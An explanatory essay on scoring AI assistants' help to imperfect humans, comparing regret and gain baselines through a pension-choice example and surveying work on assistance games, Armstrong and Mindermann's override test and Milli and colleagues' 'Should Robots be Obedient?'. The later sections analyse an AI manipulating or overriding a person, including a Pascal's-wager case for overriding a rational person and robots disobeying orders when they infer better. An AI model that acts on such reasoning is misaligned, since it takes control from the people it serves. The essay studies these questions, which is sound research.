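# How to score an AI assistant when the person it helps makes mistakes

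## What it means to score an AI's help

An AI assistant is a computer system that acts for a person, advises them, or waits while they act. The person whose goals the system should serve is its principal. To score the help, an evaluator, such as a regulator or a developer comparing two products, compares the principal's outcome with another outcome, called the baseline. Choosing the baseline is the hard part, because people pursue their own goals imperfectly. An evaluator who uses a perfect outcome as the baseline blames the assistant for some of the principal's own mistakes. Using the outcome the principal would have achieved alone avoids this problem, but the evaluator then has to find out what that outcome would have been.

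Ana must choose one of three pension plans, which are worth 100, 70 and 20 to her by her own goals. Without help, she picks the first with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.5 and the third with probability 0.2, so on average she gets 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 69. One assistant explains the plans and leaves the choice to her. Her probabilities move to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and her average rises to 80. Another assistant chooses for her. She gets 100 if it chooses the best plan and 20 if it mistakenly chooses the worst.

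### Value, regret and gain

A reward function, written R, expresses what a person wants in numbers; Ana's consists of 100, 70 and 20. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and it may involve chance, as Ana's does. The value of a policy is the average reward it brings. When one decision follows another, value is the expected sum of the rewards at all the steps. Most authors multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

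Regret is the best value attainable minus the value attained. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R),

where π is the policy under examination and V\* the value of the best policy for R. The gain over the human alone is the value attained with the AI minus the value that the person would attain without it. Ana's four cases then look like this.

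| What the assistant does | Value to Ana | Regret | Gain over Ana alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Explains the plans | 80 | 20 | +11 |
| Chooses for her, correctly | 100 | 0 | +31 |
| Chooses for her, by mistake | 20 | 80 | −49 |

Regret and gain add up to 31 in every row, so they rank the four cases the same way, but their zero points differ. The silent assistant leaves Ana exactly where she would have been, so its gain is 0, yet its regret is 31. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to optimum-based measures in general because performance below the best may still be beneficial, and a result stated relative to the best cannot separate beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones. For example, an assistant with a regret of 20 helped Ana and one with a regret of 80 hurt her, but only someone who knows the figure of 31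 can tell.

An assistant that chooses for Ana may choose wrongly. If it takes the worst plan with probability q and the best plan otherwise, its value is 100 − 80q. It beats Ana alone when q is below about 0.39 and beats the explaining assistant only when q is below 0.25. An assistant that chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time is worth 76, which is better than no assistant but worse than the explaining assistant. Choosing for Ana also requires more information at the start because, as *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes, a system that makes decisions for someone must first learn that person's reward function, whereas advice leaves the decision with the person.

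### People who choose imperfectly

Ana is boundedly rational, meaning that she pursues her goals with limited time, knowledge, attention and computing power, and so sometimes makes choices that serve those goals badly. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) builds on theories that derive behaviour from a rational use of limited resources. On such theories, someone who stops reading after the second brochure may be using her evening sensibly rather than being careless. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) expresses this idea mathematically. An agent starts with habitual probabilities of choosing each option and shifts them towards the best option only as far as its computing resources allow.

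The most common formula for imperfect choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in their value. In the version that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use,

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where s is the situation, Q(s, a) is the value the person expects from taking action a there and carrying on afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β expresses how rational the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best one. A noisily rational chooser facing Ana's three plans would average 63 at β = 0. At β = 0.02 the probabilities are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, for an average of about 81, and at β = 0.1 the best plan already gets 95 per cent.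 These figures depend on the units of value: if every plan were worth ten times as much on paper, a β one tenth the size would describe the same behaviour.

With only two options, the probability of preferring the first depends on β times the difference in their rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this two-option form to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and still describes noisy rationality as the standard model of human decision-making. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled justification for this model. It shows that if an observer knows only how far short of the best option a person is willing to fall on average, the formula above is the distribution that adds no further assumption, and each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one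 β.

Ana does not fit this formula because, when alone, she takes the second plan more often than the first. For any β above zero, the formula gives the best plan the highest probability. A noisily rational person with β of about 0.0054 would also average 69 on these plans, but with probabilities of roughly 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. The two people do equally well alone but make different mistakes, so an explanation that corrects Ana's lean towards the second plan may do little for someone whose errors are scattered. A planner is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases, and noisy rationality is one of many planners. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring what people value from what they do requires richer models of bounded rationality than this one.

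### The assistance game

So far we have been vague about what the assistant knows of Ana's goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this explicit in a model that later papers mostly call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world. Chance first sets the state of the world and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both know the prior probability of each value. At every step both players observe the state and act, each sees the other's action, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the two actions. The robot has no separate goal, and it does better the more it learns about θ.

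Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with an example about office supplies. The human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so a human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if there were no robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started out treating every θ as equally likely then infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot infers that she values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. An evaluator who scored only her first move would record making one of each as a small error, but it leaves the pair about four points better off.

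The value of a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, is the expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the possible θ. The pair with the highest value is the optimal joint policy, which assumes the human makes no mistakes. For real people, an evaluator can hold the human policy fixed, mistakes included, and find the assistant policy that gives the highest value with it, called the assistant's best response.

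*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared a simulated human working alone with the same human working with an assistant, in a building game based on Minecraft. The human knew which house to build and the assistant did not. Alone, the human completed 70.8 per cent of the house using 200 building actions. With the paper's own assistant, the pair completed 79.8 per cent and the human used 158 actions. With an assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the pair completed 71.6 per cent and the human used 203 actions. The PPO assistant was therefore close to useless, since it raised completion by only 0.8 points and saved the human no actions. Comparing the assisted pairs only with a finished house would hide this, because they fall 20 and 28 points short, which suggests one mediocre assistant and one somewhat worse. The human alone falls 29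 points short.

### The candidate baselines

The literature offers at least seven points from which to measure.

- The ideal maximiser, an imagined agent that always takes the action best for R, would get Ana 100.
- Obedience sets the mark at whatever Ana would get from an assistant that carried out her orders to the letter, which is 70 if she orders the second plan.
- The best joint policy is the most that Ana and the assistant could achieve together when only she knows R, and Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, call the shortfall from it assistance regret.
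- The person without the AI gets 69, and Ana's gain starts from there.
- The person's own expectation puts in place of that 69 the figure Ana believes she would reach alone, which might be 90 if she overrates her grasp of pensions.
- Value net of effort subtracts the cost of the time and attention Ana spends on deciding, so an explanation that takes up three evenings may be worth less to her than its 80 suggests.
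- The better of human and AI alone is the higher of 69 and whatever the AI would score by choosing unaided, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, treat it as the threshold that a human-AI team must pass to show complementarity, that is, to do better together than either does alone.

### Three questions behind one score

Evaluators want scores for different purposes, and a baseline that suits one purpose can mislead for another.

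When we compare assistants for one person and one task, subtracting the same fixed baseline from each score doesn't change their ranking, as Ana's table shows. But the AI that performs better when tested alone may not be the better helper. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's information as the improvement it makes possible over the best decision the person could reach with her own information. The paper proves that the ratio of this marginal value to the AI's standalone value can be any number from zero up. For example, a diagnostic system that mostly repeats test results the doctor has already read may be accurate but add almost nothing. Even useful information can do harm if the doctor counts the same evidence twice. The paper shows that assistance makes decisions worse exactly when the loss from misusing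 the information exceeds its marginal value.

Whether an assistant did harm is a separate question that an average cannot settle. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest; another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent of patients survive, but only the second treatment kills people who would have lived without it. The paper measures harm against a default action, counting only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default and averaging the size of the loss. It measures benefit the same way, from the cases in which the person would have done worse under the default, so average gain equals benefit minus harm.

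Ana's gain of 11 from the explanations is ambiguous by that measure. If the explanations only move her to a better plan or leave her choice unchanged, the benefit is 11 and the harm is zero. If her choice with the explanations is independent of the one she would have made without them, the benefit is 19.5 and the harm is 8.5, because they sometimes lead her to drop the best plan. Both cases are consistent with the same probabilities, so an evaluator who has only the averages cannot tell which is true.

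Penalising risk is also not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI manages Alice's $80 investment, whose return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The AI can scale the investment up to twentyfold, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An agent that maximises expected return scales it up twentyfold, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An agent that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and would rather cancel the investment. An agent that penalises harm instead never lowers Alice's expected return. It either scales up the investment or makes the clever trade, depending on how heavily it weighs harm.

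The verdict also depends on what counts as the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of a customer who does not tip a waiter. The customer has harmed the waiter if receiving a tip is the default, and otherwise has only failed to benefit him. According to the paper, reasonable people can disagree about which default is right. If Ana's employer had promised her pension advice, the assistant's silence would begin to look like harm.

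The last question is whether an assistant is good enough to deploy, and here the zero point does most of the work. For Marklund and colleagues the threshold between beneficial and detrimental is the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. They add a measure of severity, since a robot that knocks over a vase falls below the threshold without causing a catastrophe. Their second reference point, orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft world of randomly placed blocks where a city stood. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

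V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅,

where V∅ is the no-agent value and V⊥ the orthogonal value. At η = 1 the agent has undone everything that separated the world people built from an arbitrary one.

An AI assistant that passes the no-agent threshold may still not be worth deploying in the form proposed. Amin and colleagues compare the human alone, the human with the AI, and the AI alone, and each performs best under some conditions. The human-alone score also changes with practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a trial in which unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent between two waves of testing. In the second wave, the form of assistance that had worked best brought no statistically significant improvement, and a fuller version that also showed the model's judgments and confidence reduced accuracy below the unassisted level.

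## Regret against an ideal maximiser: the override test

An advertising system can raise sales by informing people about a product or by exploiting their weaknesses, and in both cases an observer sees only the purchase. In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann propose a formal way to tell informing from manipulating. They measure how far the person's behaviour after the AI has acted falls short of the best the AI could have brought about, judged by the person's own reward function. Oddly, an AI that does nothing counts under this test as having overridden a person who makes mistakes.

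### An AI that can replace a person's policy

The proposal is based on planner-reward pairs (p, R), which explain a person's behaviour by their goals, represented by a reward function R, and their way of pursuing them, represented by a planner p. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those goals and that planner would behave exactly as this person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, including how the person would act in every situation where somebody manipulates or coerces them, as well as in all others.

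The AI makes one choice, at the start. It can leave the person alone (action 0 in the paper), or it can pick a reward function Rᵃ and override her with it, after which she behaves as a perfect maximiser of Rᵃ. The AI's choice changes nothing else in the world. The override stands for anything from propaganda to drug injections and coercive brain surgery.

Suppose the person is perfectly rational on her own. Armstrong and Mindermann consider three explanations of what she does with and without the override. She may be rational throughout, wanting R on her own and Rᵃ afterwards. She may lose her rationality in the override but, by coincidence, still do exactly what she now wants. Or she may want R all along, while the AI has forced a policy on her that serves something else. We would normally call only the last of these manipulation, but all three predict the same actions, so we cannot single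 it out by watching her. They therefore take R as given and measure the damage by it.

### Why inaction counts as an override

Write V^a(R) for the value, by R, of what the person does once the AI has taken action a. The regret of that action is

Reg(a, R) = max_b [V^b(R) − V^a(R)],

where b runs over all the actions open to the AI. Under the paper's Definition 11, an action overrides the human reward function when it puts the person in a situation where her policy leads to high regret for R. The definition gives no figure for "high".

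A perfectly rational person attains V\*(R) on her own. No policy can attain more, so no action of the AI beats inaction, and the regret of inaction is V\*(R) − V\*(R) = 0. If the AI overrides her and pursues some other Rᵃ, the regret is V\*(R) minus the value of pursuing Rᵃ, as measured by R. This is positive unless the best policy for Rᵃ is also a best policy for R.

If she makes mistakes, her value on her own, V^0(R), is below V\*(R). The AI can still override her with R itself, which would turn her into a perfect maximiser of her own reward function. The maximum in the formula is therefore still V\*(R), and the regret of inaction is V\*(R) − V^0(R), which is greater than zero. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this consequence, writing that because there is "no natural zero or default", an AI that does not help the person to become perfectly rational also overrides R.

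The original model doesn't include explaining as an action, so we add it for Ana's case. The formula then gives the same regrets as her earlier table, including 31 for silence. That 31 depends on what else the assistant could have done. If it couldn't choose for her, explaining would be its best action, and the regret of silence would fall to 80 − 69 = 11. If it couldn't explain either, the regret of silence would be zero, although Ana would still get only 69.

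The formula also leaves out what the AI knows. An assistant with no idea which plan suits Ana is still physically able to sign her up for the best one, so this action is on the list and the assistant loses 31 points for staying silent. We would not normally blame someone for failing to make a choice when they lacked the information to make it.

The test also makes the opposite error, which is at least as serious. If the AI drugs Ana so that she signs up for the best plan, regret is 0, the same as if she had asked for its help. Armstrong and Mindermann concede in a footnote that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". So for a person who makes mistakes, the test uses "override" in nearly the reverse of the sense most people would give it: it counts leaving her alone as an override, but not forcing a better choice on her.

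### When changing the baseline changes the verdict

An obvious remedy is to measure from what the person would attain alone. Adding that gain to the regret gives

[V\*(R) − V^a(R)] + [V^a(R) − V^0(R)] = V\*(R) − V^0(R).

The value of the AI's action cancels when regret and gain are added, so the two measures added up to 31 in each of Ana's cases and ranked them alike. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes an equivalent fact about allocating job training or preschool places, where the rule that maximises expected welfare also minimises regret. Gain does not reveal the drugging of Ana either, since it gives the AI +31.

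With R known and the situation fixed, then, the choice of baseline matters only when an evaluator does something other than rank.

The difference between regret and gain is plainest when a regulator sets a threshold. A regulator who allows a regret of at most 25 would approve the explaining assistant and reject the silent one, while a regulator who requires a gain of at least zero would approve both. A developer who maximises commission income may also build a different product depending on which of these limits applies as a constraint. Several later proposals use such a constraint to protect inaction.

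Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking by value per pound. Suppose the explaining assistant costs £10 and an assistant that always chooses correctly costs £20. Measured from zero, the explaining assistant looks better, delivering 8 points per pound against 5. Measured from the 69 points that Ana reaches alone, the choosing assistant looks better, delivering 1.55 points per pound against 1.1.

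If two assistants serve the same people, average regret and average gain rank them the same way, because the average of V\*(R) − V^0(R) is the same for both. The rankings can differ if the assistants serve different people. Suppose one serves financial experts, who would score 95 alone and 96 with its help, and the other serves novices, who would score 40 alone and 75 with help. If everyone could reach 100, the experts' assistant has an average regret of 4 and an average gain of 1, while the novices' assistant has an average regret of 25 and an average gain of 35. Ranking assistants by average regret would therefore mostly reward them for serving people who already do well alone.

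Suppose the assistant does not know R and wants to guard against the worst case. The three plans are worth either 100, 70 and 20 to Ana, as before, or 60, 80 and 60, and she behaves the same way in either case. Without help, she gets 69 on average under the original values and 70 under the alternative ones. Leaving explanation aside, the assistant can do nothing, sign her up for the first plan or sign her up for the second.

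| Action | Regret (original / alternative) | Worst regret | Gain (original / alternative) | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 / 10 | 31 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| First plan | 0 / 20 | 20 | +31 / −10 | −10 |
| Second plan | 30 / 0 | 30 | +1 / +10 | +1 |

Regret and gain still add up to a constant for each set of values, but the constants are now 31 and 10, so the worst cases for regret and gain occur under different sets of values. An assistant that minimises the largest regret takes the first plan, while one that maximises the smallest gain takes the second.

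*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies the worst-gain rule for a firm that already has a policy in use and has only an inaccurate model of the world, with known limits on the error. The existing policy scores 0 under the rule, so the best score is never negative, and the highest-scoring policy does at least as well as the old one under every model within those limits. A more common test compares the new policy's worst-case value with the old policy's best-case value. Petrik and colleagues point out that even the old policy may fail that test. Ana's silent assistant fails it because its worst-case value is 69 and its best-case value is 70.

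The best guarantee may require choosing a plan at random. If Ana's assistant takes the first plan with probability 0.18 and the second otherwise, her expected gain is 6.4 whichever values are hers, whereas no single plan guarantees more than 1. The mixture that minimises the worst expected regret instead takes the first plan with probability 0.6, and that regret is 12 either way.

Another problem with worst-case regret is that adding a plan the rule does not select can change which plan it does select. Suppose a fourth plan is added, worth 20 by the original values and 100 by the alternative ones, which Ana would never pick on her own. Its worst regret is 80, so the rule does not select it. But it raises the best attainable value in the alternative case to 100, which raises the first plan's worst regret from 20 to 40. The second plan's worst regret stays at 30, so that plan now wins. Economists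 say that such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a failing that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes as well known. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves a stronger version, in which any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can win once somebody adds a suitably designed extra option. A firm could steer an evaluation this way by adding a product it never expects to sell. Adding an option that is inferior to another in every case would not work, because, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes, it leaves all the regrets unchanged. Neither kind of addition changes the worst-case gain of the existing plans, as long as Ana's own behaviour stays the same.

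### Overriding someone who makes no mistakes

Uncertainty about R can also give an AI a reason to override a person who needs no help. Armstrong and Mindermann show this for an AI that gives probability 1 − ε to the person wanting R throughout and a small probability ε to a "twisted" reward function. The twisted function agrees with R as long as the AI leaves her alone, but becomes Rᵃ once the AI has overridden her with Rᵃ. In effect, the AI allows a small chance that she will then really want whatever it makes her pursue.

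If the AI leaves a rational person alone, she gets V\*(R) on either hypothesis. If it overrides her, the expected value is

ε V\*(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) V^a(R),

where a is now the override with Rᵃ. The AI is free to choose Rᵃ. It can always match inaction by choosing R itself, and it can do better if it finds a reward function that is very easy to satisfy and whose pursuit does little damage by the standard of R.

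Suppose the person gets 10 on her own. The AI finds an Rᵃ on which she could score 100, and pursuing it would still earn her 9 under R. With ε at 5 per cent, the override is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55, which is more than 10. The AI therefore overrides her, even though it estimates a 95 per cent chance that she will lose a point as a result. It would do the same for any ε above about 1.1 per cent. In the paper, every reward lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between 100 and 10 must come from how hard the goals are. Over a hundred steps, a goal that yields a full point per step is worth 100, and one that yields a tenth of a point per step is worth 10.

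Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a small probability. Moving the baseline does not help, because the override gains 3.55 by the AI's mixed estimate, and its regret by R alone is only 1 out of 10, which few people would call high. The mistake is to credit the AI for satisfying wants that it created.

If the person is imperfect and the AI knows R, overriding her with R is a certain gain rather than a gamble, because it raises her from V^0(R) to V\*(R). Smitha Milli and others had argued that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational human. Armstrong and Mindermann see their own result as the darker side of that argument, since a robot that best served such a person's preferences would take control away from her.

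### The same behaviour under other reward functions

All of these verdicts take R as given, but the main part of the paper argues that R cannot be inferred from behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Ana's choices are therefore compatible with her wanting anything.

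An AI that knows nothing about R also cannot guarantee low regret. For any policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. This no-free-lunch result comes from earlier work by Everitt and others on corrupted reward signals. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) said the paper should give it less emphasis, because the new contribution was the results about simplicity.

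When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given any compatible pair, a program can recover the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little code. With a little more code, it can turn the policy into implausible pairs. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy out of habit. In another, her only goal is to follow the policy exactly, and she pursues it flawlessly. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. How slightly depends on the programming language, since a perverse language could abbreviate anything to a single character. The result holds for languages that express these basic operations briefly.

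The table shows how this affects the override test on an occasion when Ana, left to herself, would choose the second plan. It compares the assistant saying nothing with the assistant signing her up for the first plan.

| What Ana wants (value of each plan) | How she chooses | Regret of silence | Regret of taking the first plan for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 70, 20 | Imperfectly | 30 | 0 |
| Nothing: 0, 0, 0 | By fixed habit | 0 | 0 |
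| To do what she does: 0, 1, 0 | Takes the highest value | 0 | 1 |
| Not to do what she does: 0, −1, 0 | Takes the lowest value | 1 | 0 |
| −100, −70, −20 | Imperfectly, with the planner reversed | 50 | 80 |

Every row is consistent with what Ana did. The row the evaluator believes determines whether the silent assistant did anything wrong, and whether the takeover was a rescue or the worst thing the assistant could have done.

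Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must record the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to contain all such facts. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because it shows that the sensible explanation is long without showing that a shorter program produces the same behaviour. A messy process generates human conduct, and the shortest description of that conduct might well include the person's actual goals.

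The bottom row of the table does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the explanation. If an observer halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of length, and the reversal adds three bits, the reversed explanation has an eighth of the original's weight. More observation never reduces this ratio, because the two explanations always predict the same behaviour.

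The paper gives a poker example in which both readings are quite natural. Alice holds a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the algorithm she follows could distinguish them, since she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. That would require examining Alice's internal reasoning and knowing what its parts represent.

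More recent work suggests that the difficulty persists under more favourable assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out what an evaluator can learn if she already knows that a person is noisily rational. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference between the long-run values of the two actions, but many reward functions produce the same differences. An evaluator who wrongly took Ana to be noisily rational would also conclude that she likes the second plan best, because she picks it most often. The difficulty also remains when the person learns from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a no-regret learner, someone whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero as she practises. In general, her behaviour reveals only which action she prefers in each situation.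 If Ana eventually settled on the first plan, we would know that it was best for her, but not whether the second was worth 99 points or 30, and so not whether an earlier mistake had lost her 1 point or 70.

People still judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. One possible assumption is that people who say they regret a choice have probably made a mistake. An evaluator who reports a regret of 31 for Ana's assistant has made some normative assumption, and the figure means little unless the evaluator states it.

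### Proportional regret

Even an evaluator who is sure of R has to choose a unit. If we multiply all of Ana's values by ten, her preferences stay the same but the regret of silence rises from 31 to 310. Dividing regret by the best attainable value removes the effect of the unit, but the result then depends on where we set zero. The relative regret of silence is 31/100, or 0.31, but if we add 100 to the value of every plan, which also leaves her preferences the same, it drops to 31/200, or about 0.16.

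Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, divides instead by the distance between the best and the worst that any policy could attain:

PropReg(π, R) = [V\*(R) − V^π(R)] / [V\*(R) − V^min(R)].

This proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and it stays the same if we multiply all the rewards by a positive number or add a constant to them. For Ana the range is 20 to 100, so silence scores 31/80, or about 0.39, explaining scores 0.25, the correct takeover scores 0, and the mistaken takeover scores 1.

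A unit-free measure is also useful for judging how far an AI's estimate of R is from the true R. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions. Two functions are at distance zero exactly when they put all policies in the same order, and a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses such a distance to study how rewards are inferred under mistaken assumptions.

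Turner's measure treats inaction the same way plain regret does. Silence scores 0.39 because Ana makes mistakes, and it would score 0 if she made none. Unlike plain regret, the measure also depends on the worst option. If a fraudster offers a fourth plan worth −300, which neither Ana nor any assistant would take, the range widens to 400 and the proportional regret of silence falls to about 0.08, while plain regret stays at 31. An evaluator who compares scores across markets could therefore mistake the effect of fraudulent offers for an improvement in the assistants.

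Rescaling also leaves open what Ana wants. If she wants nothing, the best and worst values are equal and Turner sets proportional regret to 0, so every assistant gets a perfect score. If her reward function is the negative of the one we assumed, a score of x becomes 1 − x. Turner derives a no-free-lunch theorem from this. When both a reward function and its negative are possible, the larger of x and 1 − x is at least one half, so every fixed policy risks losing at least half of the attainable value.

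The theorem applies to an agent that never finds out which reward function is right. Turner also considers a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with the best one after t steps, an assumption he describes as optimistic. If the agent can always return to its starting point within k steps, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the true reward function. If γ is 0.99 per month, the correction comes after three months, and undoing the damage takes two more, the bound is about 0.05. The bound fails when an early step is irreversible. If Ana's assistant must immediately commit her for life to one of two plans without knowing which she prefers, no policy can protect her from the worst case, however soon she can correct the assistant.

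## Obeying orders as the baseline

An evaluator can use what obeying Ana's orders would have achieved as the baseline, which avoids comparing her with a perfect version of herself. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use this baseline in *Should Robots be Obedient?* to work out when a robot should disobey a person whose orders are an imperfect guide to her preferences. They find that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well, on average, by acting on what it has learned about her as by obeying, but that a robot with a wrong model can do worse.

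### Orders as evidence

At each step the person orders an action, and the robot then takes whichever action it chooses. As in an assistance game, only the person knows the reward they share. Every action has features, which for a pension plan might be its return and its charges, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a),

where φ lists the features and θ the weights. The robot has to learn θ from the orders. For most of the paper, Milli and colleagues assume that each round brings a new situation unaffected by earlier actions, so the robot has no reason to experiment or plan ahead.

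The person may be perfectly rational or noisily rational. The paper divides values by β, whereas the earlier formula multiplied them by β, so a higher β here means a noisier person.

A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot estimates θ from all the orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that looks best on that estimate. Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it does what the person ordered, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns, on average, over following the order:

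Oₙ = P(aₙ = oₙ)

Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, aₙ) − R(sₙ, oₙ)],

where oₙ is the order in round n and aₙ is what the robot does. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. Any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

Suppose Ana's assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the three plans are worth 100, 70 and 20 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that they are worth 60, 80 and 60. Suppose also that the assistant knows she is noisily rational with β = 20. She orders the second plan. Someone with the first set of values would give that order 18 per cent of the time, and someone with the second set 58 per cent of the time, so the chance that she has the second set rises from 20 to 44 per cent. The first plan's expected value is now 82 and the second's is 74, so the assistant signs her up for the first. If she orders the second plan again the following year,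 the chance that she has the second set rises to 72 per cent, and the assistant obeys.

A simpler inferring robot ignores its prior beliefs and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the person's orders most probable. The table compares the two robots on Ana's first order.

| Ana's first order | Probability | Robot that averages over its beliefs | Maximum likelihood robot |
|---|---|---|---|
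| First plan | 0.69 | Obeys | Obeys |
| Second plan | 0.26 | Takes the first, +7.8 | Obeys |
| Third plan | 0.05 | Takes the second, +26.5 | Takes the second, +26.5 |
| Obedience | | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Advantage | | 3.4 | 1.4 |

### Why a correct model beats obedience

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot acts on the average of θ over everything it still considers possible, and that its advantage is never negative. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's average reward equals its reward under the average weights. Obeying is always an available action, so the action with the highest average reward can't have a lower average than obeying. This guarantee holds on average, and it assumes that the robot's starting beliefs and its model of the person are correct. If Ana actually had the second set of values, disobeying her first order would leave her 20 points worse off.

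"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also proves that the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational. A rational person only orders the best action, so the robot can rule out any weights under which one of her orders was a mistake. Her current order is best under all the remaining weights, so it is also best on average. Conversely, if the robot starts by giving some probability to the true weights, it eventually learns them and stops following mistaken orders. So if it never departs from an order, the person must not be making mistakes.

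Any inferring robot whose estimate converges on the true θ eventually reaches the largest possible advantage, the gap in value between the best action and the person's average order. Its obedience converges on the probability that an order is the best one. The proof assumes the estimate becomes exactly right, but getting close is enough, because small errors in the weights can only make the robot confuse actions of nearly equal value. In Ana's example, if she kept choosing among the same plans, the averaging robot's advantage would rise from 3.4 to 7.0 and its obedience from 0.69 to 0.76.

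The worse a person's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from them. Noisier orders also carry less information, so the robot takes longer to achieve that gain. Milli and colleagues confirm both effects in simulations with ten actions and ten features, drawing the weights and features from a normal distribution.

The maximum likelihood robot is the more cautious choice early on. If any inferring robot follows a noisily rational person's first order, this one does too. It refuses a first order only if the order is dominated, meaning that no weights would make it the best action. For any other order, scaling up weights that make it best pushes its probability towards 1. No finite weights then maximize the likelihood, so Milli and colleagues cap the size of the weights at a large number. Under the cap, the best-fitting weights still give the order a probability above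 one half, so it is the best action by those weights. This guarantee doesn't hold for robots that also use prior beliefs, as Ana's second-plan order shows.

### Robots with the wrong model

The maximum likelihood robot is also less sensitive to a wrong guess about how noisy the person is. The person's behaviour depends only on θ divided by β, so if the robot has β wrong by a factor of two, it gets all the weights wrong by the same factor and still ranks the actions the same way. The averaging robot's ranking can change, because β determines how heavily it weighs an order against its prior beliefs. If Ana's assistant assumed β = 10 when the truth was 20, it would obey her first order for the second plan.

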